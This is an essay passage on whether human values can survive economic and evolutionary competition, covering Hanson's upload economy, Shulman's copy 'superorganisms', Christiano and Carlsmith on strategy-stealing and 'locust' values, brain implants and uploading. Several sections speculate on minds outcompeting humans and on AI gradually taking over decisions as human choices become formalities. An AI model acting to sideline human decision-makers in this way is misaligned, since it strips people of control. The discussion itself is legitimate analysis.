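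People today can hold values that don't help them survive or reproduce, because they are rich and breed slowly. Uploads might be neither rich nor slow to multiply.

### Hanson's upload economy

The economic argument comes from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Hanson supposed that engineers would learn to model small parts of the brain before anyone understood how the whole brain thinks, much as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding the software. He also supposed that AI would lag behind brain emulation, so human skills would stay valuable. That order now looks wrong, since AI does a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the argument about copying requires only that minds be productive and cheap to copy.

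Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't care whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and may agree even if the copy starts out in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so copying continues until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. A few such lawyers are enough to cause this, as long as there are too many to collude to keep wages up. Many other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of the new ones are copies of one woman.

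Selection in this example acts on what a mind will tolerate, even though nobody wants low wages or is especially fond of copies. Hanson expects the dominant values to become those of the few original people who would work for the least and who value life even when it is hard or short. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people in advance, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Copies also keep the original's values much more reliably than children keep their parents', which leaves less room for culture to change those values. In the Price equation, the transmission term would be small and the selection term large.

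Hanson argues that reckless copying fails in the long run. The uploaded woman who copied herself every month because she liked the idea would become numerous at first, but her copies would run short of money. Over many rounds, selection favors values that bring a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, whether in copies, skills or leisure. Leisure survives if it makes minds more productive, and other "frills" disappear. Selection would probably also work against the wish for children, since a child needs years of expensive upbringing and an adult copy can start work at once.

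Hanson also expects selection to change attitudes to risk and death. Suppose a gamble has even odds of multiplying a lineage's wealth by 2.5 or by 0.3. The average gain is 40%, but a win followed by a loss leaves only three quarters of the original wealth. A lineage that staked everything on this gamble every year would almost certainly dwindle, so selection favors caution with the whole lineage's wealth, but not with individual copies. A copy might try a venture that will probably fail but could pay very well. If it fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. Some minds would see this as death, but Hanson expects the minds that prevail to see it as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

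His 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation) describes the resulting society. Most ems work most of the time for near-subsistence wages, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects that at most about a thousand people will each give rise to a clan of billions or even trillions of copies, in an economy that doubles at least once a month. At that rate, the economy would grow about 17-million-fold in two years.

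The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepts that cheap copying would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. But he asks why employers, who could choose a tiny sample from all of humanity, wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people: humble workaholics who need hardly any personal life. In that case, he argues, most of the detail in Hanson's picture is roughly the opposite of what would happen. Caplan's objection seems right on Hanson's own premises, since investors in the 1994 essay look for people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Hanson could reply that employers have to copy whole people, so if the best engineers also love opera and argue with their friends, their copies may do the same.

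### A small difference in copying speed

Small differences are enough for selection among copies. Suppose one type of upload spends all its income on copies and doubles in number every 10 days. Another type spends about an eleventh of its income on opera and doubles every 11 days. The fast type starts as one upload in a million. Every 110 days, the fast type doubles eleven times and the opera lovers ten times, so the ratio of fast copiers to opera lovers doubles. Closing that million-to-one gap takes about twenty such doublings, so the two types are equal in number after about 2,200 days, or six years.

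| Day | Share of fast copiers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1,100 | 0.1% |
| 2,200 | about 50% |
| 3,300 | 99.9% |

The fast copiers would barely show up in a census for the first three years. They also need not arise by mutation. Bostrom thinks it is safe to assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they were uploaded, and would happily give up leisure to do it.

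The result depends on the gap in growth rates persisting. Growth could not continue at this pace, because in 2,200 days the opera lovers would double 200 times and outnumber the atoms in the Earth. Shortages would begin long before that. If shortages removed the same fraction of both types, the ratio between them would still double every 110 days, even if the total population stayed constant. If shortages slowed all copying tenfold, the two types would take 60 years to reach equal numbers. If scarce hardware went to the highest bidder, the opera lovers might disappear sooner.

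Changes of mind could also stop the takeover. The fast copiers' advantage is only about 0.6% a day. If each had a 1% chance per day of taking up opera and joining the slower type, their share would fall. Selection this weak works only on values that usually last for months, so how exactly minds are copied matters less than whether the copies keep their values afterwards.

Six years might also seem much longer to the uploads. Hanson imagined some with bodies seven millimeters tall who thought about 260 times as fast as people do, so six years would feel to them like nearly 1,600. That should be enough time to notice the trend and argue about it. It is less clear whether they could agree to stop it, since those who profited from fast copying would have the most to lose.

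### Minds without play, or without anyone

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads gradually outsource their thinking. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic, a well-written letter or even a decision about its personal life can then hire a specialist module. Modules that fit a common standard work with more partners and earn more. An upload that insists on doing its own thinking is outcompeted by those that don't. Eventually there may be no units that resemble a person, and perhaps none that are conscious. Human uploads could therefore lead to the same outcome that troubles Bostrom about replacement by machines, a rich society with nobody to enjoy it.

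Bostrom allows that the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. If a mathematics module works only with a particular language module, and both must fit the module that makes decisions, nobody could trade them separately. But human minds may be a good design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange signals quickly with other brains. He sees no compelling reason to think the same design would be best without those limits.

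In another scenario, minds stay whole and conscious but do nothing except work, perhaps "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People enjoy humor, games, love, dancing and philosophy for their own sake because such tastes were useful to their ancestors, but these tastes may not be useful to uploads. Bostrom calls minds that keep both consciousness and such activities "eudaemonic agents".

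One hope is that art and play would survive as forms of display. A peacock's tail is hard to fake because only a healthy bird can carry one. People dance, joke and write poetry partly to show qualities that others cannot see directly, and uploads might need to do the same. Bostrom doubts this, because many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads do not need in order to reproduce. There may also be easier ways to prove one's quality. Lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches as proof of wealth, and an auditor might inspect an upload's mind directly. Even if extravagant display survived, it might not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for standing by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

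The auditing point seems the strongest of these, because it would apply to friends, employers and business partners as well as mates.

Eudaemonic agents could lose the competition without dying out. They may run out of resources, as a less efficient species usually does, but their numbers may also hold steady while their share of the population and its wealth falls toward zero. Hanson predicts something like the second outcome for people who choose not to copy themselves, who would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". Their wages would collapse, but they could stop working and still get richer if they owned shares in the companies that lend to uploads.

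Bostrom would call even this outcome a disaster, because the fitter minds would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever. Someone who mainly wants a good life for themselves and their grandchildren might reasonably be content with Hanson's outcome, but the rich minority makes almost no difference to what most future minds will value.

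### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that selection would act on groups of copies. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Suppose an upload does her best work at ten in the morning. The group saves a file of her at that moment, starts a fresh copy for every short task and deletes the copy when the task ends. The copies never get tired or bored, or need to sleep. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on work that takes less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best and copy it to make the next generation. Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape, so only minds that accept deletion could use these methods fully.

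Short lives also keep values stable. A copy that lasts an hour has little time to develop new interests, and the group can test the saved file for loyalty as thoroughly as it likes before running it a billion times. Changes of mind that could have stopped the fast copiers would then be rare.

If wages have already fallen to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. A government could ban superorganisms, but countries that allowed them might grow much faster. Superorganisms might also be more willing to accept losses in war. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but is followed by retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary attackers would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost copies using hardware captured from the enemy, and its members would regard the loss as no worse than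 the usual deletions. He concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless a singleton prevented it.

Some people already have views that would make them suitable as uploads that accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned toward believing that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer that the traveler dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an upload who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about one another, so she would have a reason to train them to.

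Hanson replied in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are expensive to maintain at a large scale. Members of a team or a firm share more than citizens of a nation do, and he expects the same of uploads. A group that always restarts from one file loses what each copy learned on the job, and merging a thousand specialists back into one mind may be hard. The copy that does best on average may do worse at each task than the best specialist in that task. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains more cheaply. An upload could agree before copying, for example, that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware.

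This is a good argument against one superorganism taking over the whole economy. But Hanson grants that his system would also select for minds that accept such deals peacefully. He and Shulman disagree about how much loyalty copies would need, but both expect selection to weaken the fear of death.

### Growing now and spending later

The opera lovers in the example fell behind because they spent money on opera. They could instead put everything into copies, as the fast type does, and build their opera houses after the race is over. Their share of the population would then stop falling. If all minds can do this, what a mind ultimately wants has no effect on how well it competes, a situation writers call decoupling.

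The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an AI with other goals might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence its owner can later use for whatever they want.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates a worker's labor from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard, for example, the parent's values direct the guard's labor. Carlsmith thinks that biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive in nearly every job, but that their values could still do well if capable machines worked on their behalf. He then asks whether good values would be a handicap even with the best possible workers.

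Competition can cause some losses that everybody would like to avoid. If two groups race to settle space and burn resources that both would rather keep, they have a reason to agree to slow down. They could not reach such an agreement with a mind that likes the race itself. Carlsmith describes "locust-like" value systems, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone who wanted opera houses, or even paperclips, would keep most of a newly reached galaxy to build them, while a locust might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Anyone who copied this strategy would burn the resources they were competing for.

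Carlsmith lists less exotic handicaps too. Good agents may refuse to lie, steal, or use methods that cause great suffering. They may have to protect fragile biological humans, and they may stop to think about whether they are making a mistake while their rivals press on. They may also worry more about whether their successors will share their values. If the patient opera lovers had to spend an eleventh of their income checking that each new copy still liked opera, they would again double only every 11 days, while a lineage that did not care what its copies valued would double every 10.

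Christiano wrote that people who care less about the long term might also lose influence to AIs that care more about it, but he saw this as a one-time loss that leaves the basic argument intact. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Dai added that people cannot copy a strategy they cannot understand. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

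Even where strategy-stealing works, it preserves the love of opera only in minds that can go without opera for as long as the competition lasts. Selection still removes impatience and any desire people insist on satisfying now. If the competition never ends, an opera lover who always saves for later behaves just like a mind that cares only about growth.

The locusts matter less if physics makes a settled galaxy easy to defend, because slower groups could then keep what they reach first. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defenders would have the advantage, and so put the expected loss from ignoring locusts at around a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He concedes that he chose the most awkward opponent of all possible value systems, and that real competition might never produce it. But he sees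 a pressure in that direction, because minds that come to value power or growth for their own sake may gain an edge over those that value them only as means.

### Accepting the change

Hanson is much less worried. He accepts that competition will go on changing his descendants' values, as it changed his ancestors'. He would not think it terrible if people one day communicated only by text and lost most of their interest in music. He sees greater danger in a world ruler powerful enough to prevent such changes. He also thinks poor copies would not consider themselves victims. In the 1994 essay, he compares an upload who would rather have many poor copies than one rich copy to parents who give up money and leisure to have children.

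This comparison is fair for the first few uploads, who make the choice with ordinary human values, but weaker for later ones. If employers and lenders have selected minds that are content with hard lives, that contentment is poor evidence that nothing valuable was lost.

Carlsmith thinks even a world of locusts might not be worthless. Its inhabitants would probably have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another. They would also be conscious if every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true. He is more doubtful that such a world would contain beauty or kindness, since mutually beneficial cooperation need not extend to the weak.

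In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop, the AI researcher Beren Millidge went further and argued that competition can produce values people would recognize. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that the more common a species becomes, the more its rivals gain by specializing against it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it could keep the opera lovers from dying out. If the fast copiers' advantage shrank as they spread and vanished when they reached 60% of the population, the population would settle at 60% fast copiers and 40% opera lovers.

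Millidge points out that human values evolved under harsh competition. Affection helps allies stay together, curiosity helps animals learn, and anger leads them to punish cheats. These values evolve only when many agents have roughly equal power, remember one another's behavior and gain from trade. The agents must also be unable to calculate the best moment to betray each other, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing. Software minds may not meet these conditions. They might merge, read one another's thoughts so well that they don't need trust, or be clever enough to work out each case without relying on general rules.

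A commenter on the keynote objected that friendship for its own sake differs from friendly behavior that is merely useful. A strategic mind drops the behavior as soon as it stops being useful, and a future full of such minds would contain no real friendship, however smoothly they cooperated. The objection is serious if the minds start without human feelings and learn to cooperate only because it benefits them.

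This argument is weaker for uploads, who would start with the human capacity for friendship. Selection would remove that capacity only if pretending to be a friend was more advantageous than being one. Bostrom's auditors would make pretending difficult, because they could inspect a mind to see whether its loyalty was real. The technology that might make poetry useless as a signal could therefore help friendship survive, as long as having loyal partners was more advantageous than occasionally betraying them.

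## Whether a human mind can be joined to or moved into a machine

The hope that uploads would keep the human capacity for friendship assumes that people can move a human mind into a computer. If they can't, people will stay biological and selection will keep acting on their genes. If engineers instead build something that behaves like a person but feels nothing, people might give up their bodies for copies to which nothing matters, and the merger would not preserve human values.

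### Brain implants in late 2026

By October 2026, about a hundred people had received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Most of these trials are for people with paralysis or severe speech problems. Surgeons place electrodes in or near the brain area that controls movement or speech. The electrodes detect neural activity, and software translates it into a command, such as moving a cursor.

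Neuralink had put its brain implant in 21 people by January 2026 and in more than 30 by November. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a large study that regulators require before a company can sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that the implant is still experimental and does not cure paralysis.

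An able-bodied person using a computer mouse conveys an average of 8 to 10 bits per second. Ten bits per second means choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options every second. Several Neuralink users have reached the 8-to-10-bit range and one has passed it, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Some users have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

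Neuralink's rivals use different hardware. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh tube through a vein until it rests over the brain's motor area. Ten people received its first version, but the company paused trials of the second because of a cable problem, as Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports. Paradromics has put an implant with more than 400 electrodes into its first trial participant, a 68-year-old woman from Michigan. A computer speaks the words she tries to say, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a rate of over 200 bits per second for the device on the company's own benchmark, which does not measure how fast a patient can communicate.

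The longest record comes from the BrainGate research network, which published a study of 14 participants and 20 implants in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026. Some implants kept recording for as long as 7.3 years. Each had 96 electrodes, of which about 34 on average picked up individual neurons. Decoding improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, according to Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026). If that pattern holds, going from 1,000 electrodes to 10,000 would help no more than going from 100 to 1,000.

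Healthy people have much less reason than these patients to accept brain surgery. An earlier safety report on 14 BrainGate participants recorded 68 adverse events linked to the device, mostly irritated skin, and six serious ones linked to the device or the surgery. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that the evidence from all types of implant is fragmented, with small groups and incomplete long-term follow-up.

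These devices detect attempts to move or speak, but not what their users care about, and nobody designed them to change it. Users' values remain in their brains, so today's implants provide little evidence about whether a machine could hold them.

### What Merge Labs plans

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to connect far more of the brain with far less surgery. It has raised $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Electrodes reach only a few millimeters into the brain and can damage tissue. Ultrasound reaches many centimeters and can pick out details about a tenth of a millimeter across. A cube of brain that size holds roughly 70 neurons, so ultrasound alone cannot distinguish individual cells. Merge therefore hopes to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. Its first device might sit on the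 membrane around the brain, and a later one might work from outside the head.

Most of this technology does not exist yet. Gene therapy would probably have to deliver the proteins, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. A dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years. Even if it succeeds, users' children will not inherit the effects of a therapy that changes only neurons, just as they would not inherit an implant.

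OpenAI expects AI to interpret what users intend from limited and noisy signals (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). That is useful for somebody who can't speak, but it makes part of the output the AI's guess, and the guess will matter more when the user has only a vague idea of what they want.

### Worm, fly, mouse and human

An upload requires a record of the whole brain. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts a program as an emulation if its makers try to match a brain's biological parts and how they affect one another, in as much detail as the makers choose. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* explains that building one takes recordings of brain activity, a map of the brain's wiring, and a digital model that combines them. A program that only imitates someone's behavior does not qualify, because an emulation must behave as it does for the same reasons as the brain,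 according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex and also recorded the activity of many of its neurons.

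A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping one would take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and having people check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

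If the work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, mapping a human brain would take about 114,000 years of microscope time, and checking the map would cost between $8 trillion and $24 trillion. AI could greatly reduce the cost of checking, but the images for one person's brain would still cost over $200 billion at these prices.

A wiring map also doesn't directly show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Those details matter more for an upload than for most of neuroscience, which can often generalize from one brain to others. A researcher who wants to know how flies feed can study one fly and learn about the rest, but a model of a typical human brain wouldn't preserve the difference between a woman who loves opera and her sister who doesn't. An upload has to preserve what makes a particular person care about certain things, and nobody knows how much detail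 that takes.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly toward brain emulation, which is few for so large a task. All of this makes uploading a much more distant prospect than AI that can do most human work, though it doesn't show that uploading is impossible.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

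In his 2010 essay on the singularity, Chalmers also asks whether anybody would survive uploading even if the technical problems were solved. In destructive uploading, a machine slices and scans a preserved brain and then starts an emulation of it. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the person goes on living.

Chalmers gives an argument that a person would not survive being uploaded by a scan that destroys the brain. If the scan left the brain unharmed, the upload would naturally count as somebody else, as Kurzweil said of a copy made while he slept. Destroying the original brain does not seem like something that could turn the upload into the original person.

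Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. If no single month's replacement ends his life, then he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is entirely artificial. The doctors could also work faster, finishing in hours or seconds, which would be much like destructive uploading. One of the two arguments has to fail somewhere between gradual replacement and destructive uploading, unless a person can survive as two people. Chalmers is more confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

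The argument from small steps is weaker than it looks. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Dave might likewise gradually cease to exist, even if he didn't die in any particular month.

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI could amount to death. Many advocates of merger believe that a person is a pattern of information, made up of memories, traits and ways of thinking. Schneider objects that a computer could run the same pattern twice. The two copies could then live different lives, so they can't both be the original. A defender of the pattern view could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space, as an ordinary body does. But a file sent from a scanner to a computer does not follow such a path, so uploading would not meet this condition.

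Schneider's worry extends to people who keep their brains. If a person is a pattern, then an enhancement that rewrites enough of their memory and reasoning ends both the pattern and the person. Someone could get a series of enhancements and never know which one was fatal. She thinks people should be humble about a question this hard before they stake their lives on the answer, though she doesn't claim to have proved that merger kills.

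Defenders of psychological continuity reply that a person remains the same person through an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character. A woman of sixty may share few traits with the girl she was at six, but she changed little from each year to the next. On this view, people could survive very large enhancements if the changes came slowly and grew out of what they already wanted.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a reply to the problem of copies. Suppose surgeons could put each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and either half alone would have been enough for her to survive. If both operations work, neither of the two resulting people can be identical to her, since they aren't identical to each other. But it would be strange to count the second success as her death. Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about psychological connections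 rather than identity. Both of the resulting people have those connections to her, and an upload could have them too.

A copy can inherit a person's values whether or not it is the same person, just as a daughter can inherit her mother's. Schneider's worry about enhancement bears on values more directly than her worry about copying, because an enhancement that rewrites a person's character may also erase their values.

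### Whether the upload would be conscious

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of what causes it and what it causes. If they are right, a computer that reproduced all the relevant causes and effects in a brain would also reproduce the brain's experiences.

Chalmers supports a similar conclusion by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so her behavior never changes. She still says that the tomato looks red. There are three possibilities:

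- Her experience vanishes at one particular step. A single neuron would then make the difference between a full inner life and none.
- Her experience fades. Halfway through, she would see a dull pink while sincerely insisting on bright red, although nothing is wrong with her reasoning.
- Her experience stays the same.

Chalmers finds the last of these the most plausible. The argument is good if chips can do everything relevant that neurons do, but it contains no evidence that they can.

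### Pearce's binding argument

Pearce thinks a human mind can't be moved into a machine, at least not one made of ordinary digital chips. When someone watches a red ball roll past, different groups of neurons respond to its color, edges and motion, yet the person sees one ball in one scene. Pearce bases his argument on the difficulty of explaining how this happens, which is called the binding problem.

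Pearce starts from a view he takes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself, and Pearce supposes that it is made of experience. That alone would not give anyone a mind, because eighty billion neurons, each with a speck of experience, would be "mind dust" rather than a single mind, just as 1.3 billion Chinese people would not become one mind by holding hands. Neurons that fire at the same moment are still separate cells, so he thinks timing can't explain how their experiences combine either.

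Quantum physics allows the kind of whole that Pearce's view requires, because even complete descriptions of each entangled particle separately do not fully describe the particles together. He conjectures that a perceived object is a coherent quantum state spread across many neurons. But a digital computer keeps every bit at a definite 0 or 1 and corrects quantum disturbances as errors. So on his view no program could be a unified subject of experience, and an upload would be a zombie, a system that processes information without feeling anything.

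The physicist Max Tegmark raised the best-known objection to theories of this kind. The brain is warm and wet, and collisions with surrounding molecules destroy quantum coherence between its parts. In 2000 Tegmark calculated that this takes between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds. Neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire, at least ten billion times as long, so coherence would be gone before it could affect a thought.

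Pearce accepts the short coherence times. He suggests that being a quantum computer that runs through 10^13 or more coherent states every second would feel like ordinary life, much as separate film frames look like continuous motion. Signals from the eyes would select among these states, about 150 milliseconds behind events. He predicts that sufficiently sensitive instruments would find coherent states in the brain that match the objects a person perceives, where most scientists expect noise. He grants that, without such instruments, his proposal is little more than hand-waving.

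His answer explains why we would not notice the frames, but not how they form. Light travels less than a thousandth of a millimeter in 10^-15 seconds, the figure Pearce uses for the brain. No signal could pass between the neurons for color and those for motion within one frame, so something would have to build up coherence between them over many frames while the surroundings kept destroying it.

Pearce also argues that consciousness affects behavior, since people talk about it, and something with no effects could not make them talk. If so, a computer without consciousness should fail at something. He expected it to fail at perceiving a fast-changing world, and pointed out that a bumblebee outperformed the robots of the time. But driverless cars, which run on classical chips, now combine colors, edges and motion into objects well enough to carry passengers through city traffic. Even if they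 feel nothing, they show that this kind of perception does not require quantum coherence.

Pearce is more persuasive when he argues that intelligence alone doesn't bring consciousness. In his 2012 essay, he observes that the most intense experiences, such as agony and panic, are among the oldest in evolution, while we can barely feel ourselves thinking in words. A machine that is brilliant at mathematics might therefore have no experiences. This is a stronger reason to doubt consciousness in a newly designed AI than in a faithful emulation, which would reproduce the mechanisms of panic as well as those of mathematics.

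Even if Pearce is right, merger by implant could still work, because his argument rules out only moving a mind out of the brain and into a digital computer. He doesn't object to chips that give a biological brain more knowledge, and he allows that quantum computers might have minds in the distant future.

### What a human adds to a faster machine

An implant can work perfectly and still leave its owner with little to do. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* describes a prototype that Neuralink's engineers built in October 2026, which lets a patient think "Hey Neuralink" and then a task. An AI agent called Grok carries out the task on the computer by itself, so the patient only makes the request.

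Musk hopes that a faster connection will keep people useful. But the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, whom Paradromics cites, estimate that all human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. If the limit lies in the brain, a faster connection will not remove it. Paradromics puts the rate needed to coordinate the joints at 465 bits per second, so an implant could convey movement in much more detail, which would help somebody control a robot arm but not decide faster.

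Suppose a project would take a skilled person 100 hours, including one hour of deciding what it should achieve and whether the result is acceptable. An AI that works a thousand times as fast can do the other 99 hours of work in about six minutes. If a human with an implant still takes an hour to make the decisions, the project takes 66 minutes. If the AI makes the decisions too, the project takes six minutes, so a company that keeps the human takes eleven times as long as a rival that doesn't.

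A defender of merger can answer that human values shape the outcome during that one hour. Carlsmith's distinction between labor and the values that direct it applies here, since a person can set a goal without doing any of the work. But ten bits are only enough to pick one plan out of 1,024, and the AI wrote all 1,024. If people can't check what the plans would do, their choice gradually becomes a formality, and the AI in effect replaces them even though everyone still has an implant.

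Uploads would not have this speed limit, because a computer could run them faster than a brain runs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that uploads could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking while AI becomes more powerful. To do that, they would have to arrive before superhuman AI. Otherwise they would enter an economy full of minds that engineers designed for the work, and human minds may be as uncompetitive in software as they were in biological brains.

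### Which failures would stop biological selection

If uploading is impossible, or too expensive for all but a few, biological selection on human values continues, because people with implants still have children.

The same is true if uploading works but people come to believe that it kills them or produces zombies, because they will refuse it. Their refusal has the same effect on selection whether or not they are right.

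Mistaken confidence has the opposite effect. If everyone believes destructive uploading is safe, goes through with it, and leaves no children behind, biological selection on human values ends, whatever the truth about identity or consciousness. If Schneider's fears are correct, billions of people have died, but their copies may still love what they loved. If Pearce is correct, the copies feel nothing and cannot love at all. In both cases, the human line has ended rather than escaped selection. Copies that behave differently can still multiply at different rates, and selection can act on their dispositions even if they feel nothing.

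Replacement by faster machines stops biological selection only if the humans die or stop having children. People whose role had become a formality could still raise families, like those on Moravec's preserve.

Opinion on uploading will probably stay divided, since no experiment can show an outsider whether a copy is the same person or feels anything. So if distrust of uploading passes from parents to children, through genes or upbringing, it will spread among the people who stay biological.

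## How fast biological selection changes human values today

How much it would matter if merger ended biological selection on values depends on how strong that selection is now. Its speed depends on how much of the variation in people's values is associated with genetic differences, and on how much the number of children people have varies with their values. The evidence suggests that the selection pressure is real but slow. Values that parents teach their children can spread much faster.

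### How heritable values are

Most estimates come from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike, researchers attribute the extra likeness to genes. The simplest formula is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

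Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, review a study of Danish twins born in the 1950s. The correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a heritability estimate of 0.34, close to the 0.30 from the study's fuller model.

Political attitudes are at least as heritable as family size. Hatemi, Medland and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic influences on political ideologies*, report that earlier twin studies put their heritability between 30% and 60%. Their own analysis of more than 12,000 twin pairs found genetic influence however they measured ideology, except when a question used the phrase "Left–Right". Dawes and Weinschenk (2020), in *On the genetic basis of political orientation*, put heritability at about 40%. That is fairly typical, since a review of twin research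 described in *Missing compared to what?* found an average of 49% across nearly 18,000 traits.

Genes seem to influence politics only in adulthood. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a study of people aged 9 to 75 in which identical twins were more alike in conservatism than fraternal twins only from age 20. It also cites an estimate of genetic influence of 0.56 from twins who grew up apart, which is useful because they did not share a home.

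The evidence on religion is more mixed. *NIDA-Drug Addiction Treatment Outcome Study (DATOS) Relapse as a Function of Spirituality/Religiosity* briefly summarizes twin research in which genes explained about half of the differences in spirituality and shared upbringing explained none. Shared upbringing does affect churchgoing, though. *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, an analysis of an international survey, found that people call themselves more religious if their mother or father visibly practiced a religion. That survey cannot separate the effects of teaching and genes, because parents pass on both.

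The wish for children is harder to measure. Danish researchers asked twins when they had first tried to conceive. Mills and Tropf report that genes accounted for 52% of the differences in this timing among women and 35% among men. But only about a tenth of the genetic influence on the number of children overlapped with the genetic influence on timing. Much of the rest could work through health, the physical ability to have children, or success in finding a partner. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, a Swedish twin study, does not isolate the wish for children either, because its data do not show who chose to have no children.

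Twin estimates can be too high or too low. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the formula counts some of the effect of that treatment as genetic. If people marry those who share their politics, fraternal twins inherit more similar genes than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low. Estimates from DNA tend to be lower than those from twins. In 2015, Tropf and colleagues compared unrelated women and found that common genetic variants explained about 10% of the differences in family size, a third of the Danish twin figure. Hatemi and colleagues searched for individual variants that influence ideology and found none that passed the usual statistical threshold, presumably because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect.

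Heritability also changes with circumstances. Among Danes born since 1870, the heritability of family size has ranged from almost zero to about 40%. Mills and Tropf favor the explanation that genes matter more when people are freer to choose how many children to have. So an estimate that political attitudes are 40% heritable describes some recent populations, mostly in rich democracies, and may not apply to others.

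### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a short formula to predict how far a trait will move in one generation:

R = h² × S

Here h² is heritability. S, the selection differential, is the average of the parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of everyone in their generation. R, the response, is how far the average moves among the children. S is also the selection term of the Price equation. If children resemble their parents only because of genes, the transmission term cancels part of S, because the children fall back toward the old average.

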